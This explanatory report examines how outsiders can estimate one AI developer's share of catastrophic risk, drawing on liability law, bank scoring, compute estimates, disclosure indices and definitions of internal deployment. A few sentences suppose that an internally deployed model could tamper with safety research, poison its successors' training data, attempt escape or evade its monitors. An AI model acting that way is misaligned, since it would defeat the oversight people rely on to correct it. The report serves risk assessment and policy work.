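# What outsiders can know about an AI developer's share of catastrophic risk

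## What a risk share is and which facts it needs

A risk share is the percentage of the total risk of an AI catastrophe that an estimator attributes to one developer. It works like market share, with risk in place of sales, so a company with a 30% share accounts for 30% of the risk that all AI developers together create. Estimating it requires facts about the company's computing power, the models it uses in-house or has not released, and what has gone wrong with those models. The company itself holds most of these facts.

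The percentage means little without a definition of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill the advocacy organisation drafted for US state legislatures, sets the threshold at a hundred deaths, substantial injury or illness to five hundred people, more than a billion dollars of property damage within twelve months, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Surveys of experts often ask about human extinction instead. A developer whose models are unusually good at breaking into computers could account for a large share of the risk of billion-dollar damage but a small share of the risk of extinction.

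### Who would use one

Bank supervisors already set duties by a share of roughly this kind. Under the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international banking standards, supervisors score the world's largest banks by their share of the group's total activity. The Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the yearly figures and the extra capital each range of scores requires. A bank that scores 130 to 229 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and one that scores 530 to 629 must hold 3.5%. An AI regulator could scale audits or reporting duties in the same way.

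Courts have divided damages by market share when nobody could tell whose product did the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs' mothers had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy, and a generation later the daughters could not identify the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court let them recover damages from DES makers in proportion to each maker's share of the market. It reasoned that, over many cases, each company would pay for about as much damage as its own DES had caused. In *Brown v. Superior Court*, a later DES case before the same court, the trial judge had ruled that a defendant owes only its market share of an award. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) lists market share liability among the existing doctrines that courts might apply to AI.

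The Future of Life Institute's model bill would let a victim collect full damages from any frontier developer in the "chain of development", such as the company that built a base model or the one that later fine-tuned it. The company that paid could then recover money from the others according to each one's "proportionate causal contribution". This depends on how much each company's work on the model's capabilities and deployment contributed to the harm, and on how close that work was to the harm in time and function. Such a contribution is a share of a harm that has already happened, while a risk share concerns harm that might happen, so a developer with 5% of the risk may still turn out to be the sole cause of a disaster.

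Insurers also have to estimate future risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a mandate that would require only the few frontier developers to insure against specific catastrophic risks. One option under this mandate is to encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear power operators eventually did. The members would have to agree on how much each pays. Investors could take on part of the risk through catastrophe bonds, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that someone has to quantify the risk before issuing such a bond, and that frontier companies know far more about it than the market does.

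The closest published equivalent of an AI risk share is probably in Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). Under this proposal, if a developer caused $500 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, the other frontier firms would cover the remaining $400 billion, each in proportion to its riskiness. A firm with a quarter of that group's riskiness would owe $100 billion. Friedman would approximate riskiness with a formula based on compute, parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) and revenue from AI products. His precedent is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the US agency that insures bank deposits and charges banks by formula. A shorter statement of the proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists only compute and revenue, so the choice of inputs is apparently not settled.

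Ethicists would use a risk share to apportion blame or the duty to make amends. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* that a wrongdoer should be liable for a loss only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to it. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These are whole classes of actor, whereas a risk share would divide responsibility among individual companies.

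This way of dividing things has a known problem. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, explains what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the share-of-the-total view, under which two friends who together save a hundred lives each get credit for fifty. Parfit rejected the view with an example. Four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. Under the share-of-the-total view, you get credit for 25 lives if you join and ten if you go elsewhere. But 110 people live if you go elsewhere, and only a hundred if you join.

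A risk share divides up the risk that exists. How much that risk would change if one company left is a separate and harder question. If a developer with 30% of the risk closed tomorrow, the total would fall by 30% only if no rival took over its staff, chips and customers. Elon Musk, whom Friedman quotes on humanoid robots and superintelligence, relies on the idea that others would carry on without him when he says "it's happening whether I do it or not". The total could also fall by more than 30%, because a company that makes its rivals hurry may add more to the total than its own share.

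### The simplest formula

Choose one measurable quantity, an input, and write $x_i$ for developer $i$'s amount of it. The simplest estimate of the developer's share is

$$s_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}$$

that is, the developer's figure divided by the sum of all developers' figures. The Basel Committee uses exactly this for each of its 13 indicators. At the end of 2024 the banks in its sample had total exposures of about €112 trillion, so a bank with €3.4 trillion had 3% of the total and scored 300 basis points for size. The Committee then averages such scores within five categories and across them, with equal weight for each category. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the results can surprise the people who chose them: the Committee put a cap on one category after finding that it moved the scores more than intended.

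For AI, the hard part of calculating a share is the denominator, the total across all developers. If three developers have 40, 40 and 20 units of compute, the first has a share of 40%. But if the third has concealed 100 more units, the true total is 200 and the first developer's share is 20%, even though nothing about the first developer has changed and it may have published all its figures. One developer's secrecy therefore makes every developer's share uncertain. Bank supervisors face a mild form of this problem every year, and the Basel Committee warns that correcting one bank's data changes the scores of all the banks in the sample. The gap in AI developers' data may be far larger than a correction, and an honest estimator can then give only a range.

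Calculating a share also requires deciding whom to count. The Basel sample consists mainly of the 75 largest banks, and some smaller banks report their figures but aren't included in the sum. In *Sindell*, the plaintiffs had sued only five of about two hundred DES makers. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that those five would together bear all the damages, although their combined share of the market might be considerably less than the whole. If the five had sold half the drug, each would have paid twice its true share. Counting only the American AI companies for which figures are available inflates their shares in the same way.

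### Compute and the other inputs

Compute means the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a training run's size is its total FLOP. The unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Estimators use it to add up a company's mix of older, newer and rival chips. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision usual in training, so 30,000 of them working at 40% of that rate would take a little over three months to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP.

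Training sets a model's parameters. Running the model, called inference, uses those parameters to answer a question or perform a task. The same chips can do both, so a count of a company's chips does not reveal the size of its training runs. The final training run, which produces the released model, does not include the experiments that came before it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything the developer spends on the work leading to the final system, chiefly to close loopholes around distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often larger one, and a narrow count could leave out the cost of the larger model.

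A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Drafters of laws often define the threshold in FLOP. The Future of Life Institute's definition requires a training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, with the number in square brackets so that each state can substitute its own. It also requires that the company develop, maintain or control a model capable of catastrophic harm.

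Compute is one of four kinds of input, and each could bear on catastrophic risk in its own way:

- Compute: more of it generally allows a developer to train more capable models and to run more copies of them, or to let each copy work longer on a problem, which raises the amount of harm that misuse or a loss of control could do.
- Internal deployments: a model at work inside the company often has weaker safeguards and wider access than a public one, so that if its aims were wrong or an intruder took it over, it could tamper with safety research or poison the training data of its successors.
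- Unreleased models: a model that the public cannot use may be more capable than anything on sale, while outsiders have no chance to find its faults and a thief who copied it would obtain those capabilities before anyone had prepared for them.
- Incidents: break-ins, attempted escapes and similar failures indicate how often a developer's safeguards give way and how serious the consequences are.

Definitions of internal deployment differ. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that does privileged tasks, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. The second, wider definition is better for estimating risk, because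 a model can still cause harm inside the company after the company starts selling it. Here, internal deployment therefore means a company's use of its own model, whether or not the public can also use it. A model can be both internally deployed and unreleased, so an estimator who adds the two inputs together has to avoid counting it twice.

### Who is looking

How much of this an estimator can fill in depends on their access to information. The public can draw on what companies publish, press reports, users' complaints and researchers' tests of released products. Nearly all of this is missing for internal deployments. According to Kwon and Casper, internal systems produce none of the signals that a system on the market gives off whether or not its maker wants it to.

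A regulator can receive confidential reports and in some cases demand documents. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with the power to demand. Officials may need to know a company's training compute or what its systems can do to establish that the law covers the company, but they often have no authority to demand this information until they have established that.

An auditor or evaluator with access by contract may see more than either, under a promise of confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues propose high-level summaries for the public and sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. Their example is the fraction of a company's inference that goes to internal models. An outsider could use this figure to judge how capable those models are in practice, but if it became public, rivals might speed up their own internal research. An auditor who works with a single developer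 obtains only the numerator of a risk share, because the denominator also requires information from every other company.

Banking avoids most of this by making the data public. National authorities are to require every bank with exposures above €200 billion to publish all 13 indicators, and the Basel Committee publishes the denominators, so anyone can recompute a bank's score.

### Facts withheld and facts nobody has

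A developer knows how many FLOP its latest training run used, or could quickly find out. If outsiders don't have the number, the developer has withheld it, and disclosure would give it to them. But no disclosure rule can reveal the probability that a given model will cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows it, including the developer.

The spread of expert opinion suggests how deep this ignorance is. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, puts the risk of catastrophe between 10% and 25%, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50%. Amodei can see what his company withholds from outsiders, and he still gives a wide range. These estimates are for AI as a whole, and one model's contribution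 must be even harder to judge.

Some of the ignorance does cancel out. Suppose that every developer's risk equals its input times a hazard rate $k$, the risk per unit of input. If $k$ is the same for all, it appears above and below the line and drops out of the formula, and one can state the shares without any idea of the total risk. But developers surely differ in how carefully they work. Give each its own rate and the formula becomes

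$$s_i = \frac{k_i x_i}{\sum_j k_j x_j}$$

Two developers with 60 and 40 units of compute have risk shares of 60% and 40% if their risk per unit is equal. If the smaller one has three times the risk per unit, its share is 67% and the larger one's is 33%. Full disclosure would supply each developer's compute ($x$) but only hints about its risk per unit ($k$), such as descriptions of safeguards and records of past failures.

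The Basel Committee scores a bank by how much damage its failure would do to the world economy, and deliberately leaves out how likely the failure is. With an AI catastrophe, people disagree mostly about the likelihood, so a share that leaves it out measures the size of a developer's stake but little of the danger.

A company that has never tested whether a model can evade its monitors has no result to withhold. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish may discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, because they might have to report what they find. A badly designed disclosure rule could therefore mean that nobody learns a fact that the company would otherwise have found and kept to itself.

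## How outsiders estimate a developer's computing power

Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they use. But a million chips need electricity, buildings and billions of dollars, and some of this is visible from outside. Compute is therefore probably the input that outsiders estimate best. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. In September 2026 it released estimates of the compute that five American developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents the results, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the calculation for each company. The newest estimates are for the end of 2025, and several of these developers have greatly increased their compute since then.

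### From raw evidence to an interval

The evidence differs from company to company. OpenAI has stated how much electrical power its data centres can draw. Nvidia and other chip makers report their sales, which Epoch AI uses to estimate how many chips Google and Meta own. Journalists have reported what OpenAI and Anthropic pay cloud companies to rent computers. Listed companies publish accounts. Satellite images show how far construction has got at the largest data centres.

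The next step is to convert all this into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the page that hosts the estimates, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. (Training often uses longer 16-bit numbers, and an H100 performs only about half as many of those operations per second.) Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The rule uses maximum speeds from specification sheets and ignores memory, the connections between chips and idle time, so two fleets with the same H100-equivalent total may do quite different amounts of useful work.

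Almost every number in these calculations is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. Its researchers choose a range for each unknown quantity and decide which values in the range are more likely. A computer then picks a random value for each quantity, calculates the company's compute, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% interval.

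Such an interval shows how confident the researchers are, given their assumptions. It isn't a margin of error like an opinion poll's, because nobody has sampled the chips. Epoch AI admits that several of the ranges involve guesswork and calls one of the most important, the range for Meta, "vibe-sy". If the true value of an input lies well outside the range the researchers gave it, the interval will also miss the true figure, however many times they run the simulation.

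### OpenAI, step by step

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its compute over time in terms of electrical power. It gave 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. The documentation shows how to get from the last of these figures to a number of chips:

1. Decide what the figure means. It could refer to IT power, which is what the servers and network equipment can draw, or to the whole building with its cooling. Epoch AI gives IT power a probability of 90%. If the figure covers the whole building, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Allowances for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's own number bring the result to 1,950 megawatts (MW), with an interval from 1,441 to 2,291.
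2. Work out which chips OpenAI uses. It rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips it added each year match what Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for delivery and installation. If H100s made up 60% of Nvidia's sales, measured by the power they draw, then 100 MW of new capacity would include 60 MW of H100s.
3. Divide the power by what each kind of chip needs. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s.

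The computing power that 1.9 GW can support depends heavily on the mix of chips. It could run either about 1.3 million H100s or about 910,000 GB200s, which are equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI had both kinds, and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents falls between those two totals.

The estimates for the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 are about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's power capacity grew less than tenfold in those two years, while its estimated compute grew about 17-fold because newer chips do more work per watt. The early figures are the least reliable. A stated 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so rounding alone could make the 2023 estimate wrong by a quarter.

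Epoch AI's researchers also estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from its spending on cloud computing, reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. They used these totals to estimate its spending rate at the end of each year, then divided by the hourly price of an H100-equivalent. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024 it gave 506,000, about a third more than the power method, though the intervals overlap. Errors could still make the two results match by chance, but when the methods nearly agree, neither is likely to be badly wrong.

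Suppliers' disclosures are vaguer. Nvidia told its shareholders that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. Nvidia almost certainly meant OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but did not say how much revenue was involved.

### The other four developers

The table below gives the estimates for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The fourth column is the top of each interval divided by the bottom, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

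| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1.7 | The company's own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 2.5 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's portion |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's portion |
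| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | 1.3 | Chip counts at two known data centres |

OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of power. OpenAI had a motive to make a competitor look small, so Epoch AI allowed for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. About half of this power probably went to Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does roughly a quarter less work per watt than the Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet. Separate evidence about Amazon's chips supports a total above a million H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, Amazon was running about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents, on an Indiana campus that it reportedly built for Anthropic, and Anthropic rented many other chips elsewhere.

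The spending figures fit less well. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which is 42% of OpenAI's bill, yet the memo gave it about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain some of the gap. Accounts that Anthropic has since published support late growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 at $2.33 billion. If the press had the year's total right, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much. OpenAI's spending was rising quickly too, so late growth probably explains only part of the gap.

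For Google DeepMind, the number of chips is the easier half of the problem. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of them were up and running. Google's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute served Google Cloud, its business of renting out computers and software. But the cloud half includes businesses' use of Gemini, DeepMind's model family. Epoch AI attributes about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest to DeepMind:

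$$3.42 \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.57 \text{ million}$$

Both percentages are largely guesses, though Alphabet's financial reporting gives them some support. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 for a cost category that is mostly shared AI research and development (R&D). OpenAI's R&D expenses were $19 billion, so DeepMind may well have worked on a similar scale. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, since it would leave only a tenth for consumers' use of Gemini, advertising, search and everything else outside the cloud business.

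Meta's AI computing power is hard to estimate for the same reason, and there are fewer clues. Much of its compute goes to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but capital spending also covers things other than AI chips. Epoch AI assumed that the AI lab's portion was between a third and four fifths, so Meta's interval is the widest in the table. Meta had also signed a large contract with the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave's filing for early 2026 showed that two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of its revenue, and that no other customer provided more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, and most of the contract had yet to start.

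The computing power of SpaceXAI, called xAI until SpaceX bought it, is the easiest to estimate. Most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and the company has stated many of the chip counts. These add up to about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The main uncertainties are whether part of an extension was already running and how much the company rented elsewhere. Epoch AI's launch post gave a total of 615,000, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. The slightly higher figures in the table come from Epoch AI's documentation, which it keeps up to date.

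### Chips owned and chips used

Counting the chips each company owns would produce a very different ranking. Google would come first by a wide margin, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost none, because they rent nearly all their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip toward the cloud company's total, while the September estimates count it toward the total of the developer that uses it. Use is the better basis for estimating a developer's share of risk, since the developer decides which models the chips train and run. Ownership still matters a little, because Meta, for example, could move chips from advertising to its AI lab without buying any, and outsiders might not notice.

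Anyone who mixes counts of chips owned with counts of chips used will count some chips twice. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents. By the middle of 2026 SpaceX's two sites had about 1.4 million, and Epoch AI estimates that 1.1 million of those remained for SpaceXAI. An outsider who had missed the contract would have credited the chips rented by Anthropic to SpaceXAI. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October.

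Compute is harder to assign when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, so Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic includes it. OpenAI did not pay when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, and the estimate for OpenAI probably leaves that compute out. Epoch AI thinks that including or excluding such compute could change either company's figure by 10% to 25%. Following the companies' accounting makes sense for a study of their resources, but an estimator of risk should probably include the compute no matter who pays for it, because a model can do as much harm running on Microsoft's chips as on OpenAI's.

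The worldwide total is uncertain too, because chip makers count a chip when they sell it, often months before anyone switches it on. They had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the total. Recommender systems, smaller developers and models for video, biology or robotics presumably account for much of the rest.

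Epoch AI says that it covers five American developers because that is how far its research has progressed, and it knows the American industry best. It omits the leading Chinese developers and the in-house AI labs of Microsoft and Amazon. Its separate estimate of Chinese-owned chips excludes any smuggled in despite US export controls.

The table's intervals for different companies can depend on the same unknowns. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Google and Meta probably both have more chips than it estimates. Epoch AI therefore warns that an overlap between two companies' intervals doesn't by itself make it plausible that the lower-ranked company has more computing power.

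### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates from press figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, and that R&D took a larger share in 2024. R&D includes experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never releases, as well as final training runs.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the R&D money goes to final runs. They could do this for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on R&D compute. Both companies also publish most of their models, which makes the FLOP of their training runs easier to estimate. To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu used this formula:

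$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Peak speed is the chip's maximum number of operations per second, here $9.89 \times 10^{14}$. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the factor of 3600 converts seconds to hours. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 50,000 draws, varying utilisation from 15% to 35% and the hourly price from $1.50 to $3.00. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score, but how much lower is unclear because the range is 5% to 20% in their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix.

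They found that final training runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's R&D compute spending and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. So all three companies spent most of their R&D compute money on something other than final runs, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. They cover only three companies, and one of them, OpenAI, did not publish the figures. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's percentage falls to about 12%. Z.ai's published figure covers only the compute services it bought from others, so its true R&D total is higher and its percentage for final runs is lower. Final runs also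 probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, which is what the percentages measure, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting.

This matters for estimating a developer's share of risk because legal thresholds usually concern the training of a particular model. If OpenAI's 2024 figure is typical, a measure that counts only final runs misses about nine tenths of what a frontier developer spends on R&D compute, including whatever goes into unreleased models. It could also distort comparisons between companies. Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute for final runs, because they can copy what has worked for others and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. If the pattern holds more widely, a follower can build a capable model with little compute, and any measure based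 on compute alone will understate its share of risk.

### The size of a single training run

Estimating the FLOP of one run is easy if the developer publishes enough. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

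Outsiders can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in about 66 days.

Outsiders lack nearly all of these numbers for most closed models, meaning models whose parameters the developer keeps private. Knowing the parameter count might not be enough, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. The size of the data centre can also be misleading. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. An outsider who assumed that Meta had used the whole cluster would have overestimated the run's computing power threefold.

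An estimator without technical details can work from the developer's budget. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025. Across the three companies that Denain and Wu compared, final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of such spending. If OpenAI's share was in that range, and its price and utilisation were within their ranges too, the lowest values together give about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and the highest about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$, more than ten times as much. This range is somewhat too wide, because the quantities are unlikely to all lie at the same extreme. It is also for all of OpenAI's final runs that year combined, and one model may have taken most of the total or only a fraction of it.

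Without better evidence, outsiders can also extrapolate from past growth. The compute used in the largest language-model runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. That implies growth of 8 to 11 times over eighteen months, but only if the trend continued and the model followed it. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models beyond early 2025. Unless the developer or a leak provides a better clue, an outsider's estimate for a closed model from 2026 could easily be wrong by several times in either direction, and perhaps by a factor of ten.

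### What developers volunteer

A developer could end much of this guesswork by publishing three or four numbers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, has scored developers since 2023 on 100 indicators of how much they publish. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives 13 companies an average of 40.69 points, compared with 58 in 2024. Training compute is among the topics they reveal least about.

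Nine of the indicators concern compute, covering the hardware and computation that went into the company's main model, the energy use and environmental effects, and how the company allocates its compute. If companies disclosed this allocation, outsiders would not have to estimate it, as Denain and Wu did. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train its model, along with the energy used. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, although it was still one of the three highest scorers overall.

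The average fell partly because the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies to the Index that all scored 32 or less. Without those four, the average would be about 49. But companies do seem to have become less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points, including OpenAI, which lost 14, and Meta, which lost 29. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three others satisfied none of the indicators on basic facts about the model, such as its size, which an outsider would need to calculate training FLOP.

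EU law requires developers to give regulators some compute figures, but the Index scores only public information, and developers have little reason to publish more. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a company's compute well even when its score is low. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney came last, with 14 points each. Yet Epoch AI can estimate xAI's fleet, now SpaceXAI's, more precisely than any other, because most of it is in two enormous data centres and the parent company had to describe them to investors.

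### What investors have to be told

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, on a form called an S-1. SpaceX filed one in May 2026, which states that Colossus 1 and 2 provide about 1.0 GW of compute power. The figures for rented compute are much less clear, because SpaceX combines cloud computing with other infrastructure costs and gives only the increase from 2024 to 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI inferred that the AI business probably spent between $1 billion and $2 billion a year on cloud compute, enough to rent roughly 57,000 to 114,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each.

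Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter. The half-year total was $8.95 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. In May, Epoch AI had cited press reports of about $3 billion for the first quarter and $6 billion for the second. These leaked figures were close to the published ones, which is some reason to trust leaked spending figures for companies that have published no accounts.

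Anthropic does not disclose its capacity in gigawatts or the proportions of Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips in its fleet, so an outsider has to guess an hourly price per chip to convert its spending into a number of chips. Spending of $5.6 billion a quarter pays for about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at $2.00 an hour and 2.1 million at $1.20, and both prices fall within ranges that Epoch AI has used for large customers in recent years. The accounts are far more reliable than a rival's memo, but the range they give for the fleet's size is nearly as wide as the memo's.

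The prospectus reveals more about how Anthropic divides its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 and free access to Claude at most another 7%. At least 66%, or $5.9 billion, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The accounts don't separate these three, so outsiders can't tell how much compute goes to models used inside the company. They also can't calculate the percentage that goes to final training runs, which Denain and Wu did for the Chinese companies. Anthropic's total is now roughly known, but its models are closed and the FLOP of its final runs isn't available.

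The largest numbers in the prospectus, Anthropic's commitments to buy compute and infrastructure, are the least useful for estimating its current compute. Some of the contracts run into the mid-2030s, and from early 2027 Anthropic can leave its SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. The reported totals also differ, apparently because the outlets counted different things, such as leases, upper limits and newer deals. Forlini puts the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, and Tom's Hardware adds up the individual deals to about $782 billion to $807 billion. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), which describes a longer version of the document, gives $900.9 billion.

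OpenAI, which is estimated to have the largest fleet of any developer, has filed a prospectus confidentially and postponed its listing to 2027. It has therefore published no comparable accounts, and outsiders still depend on its three rounded power figures and press reports.

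## What is known of internal deployments and unreleased models

Company accounts such as Anthropic's prospectus reveal little about how developers use their own models. Most of what outsiders know comes from developers' voluntary announcements, along with a few leaks and accidents.

### Which models count

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as covering only systems that the developer alone can use, as Kwon and Casper do. Most of the team work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Kwon and Casper also require the system to be doing useful work, which excludes tools that aren't yet in operation.

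Charnock and colleagues' wider definition depends on whether a model performs "privileged tasks", which include AI research, core infrastructure maintenance, machine-learning engineering, training data generation, model evaluation and safety research.

The choice of definition changes how long Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, counts as internally deployed. Under the exclusive-use definition, its internal deployment ended on the day customers could use it. Anthropic's engineers continued to write code with it after that, so under the privileged-task definition the deployment lasted for as long as they kept using it that way. Anthropic's records of its staff's coding sessions cover both Opus 4.6 and a model that the public couldn't use. An estimator who applied the exclusive-use definition to those sessions would discard everything Opus 4.6 did after its release and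 keep only the unreleased model's work, even though engineers gave both models the same kinds of task.

The privileged-task definition is wider in some respects, but it can exclude systems that the exclusive-use definition includes. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only inside the company, on the code of Instagram and Facebook. This satisfies the exclusive-use definition, but testing these apps has little to do with building AI, so it probably isn't a privileged task. Leaving the tool out has little effect on an estimate of catastrophic risk.

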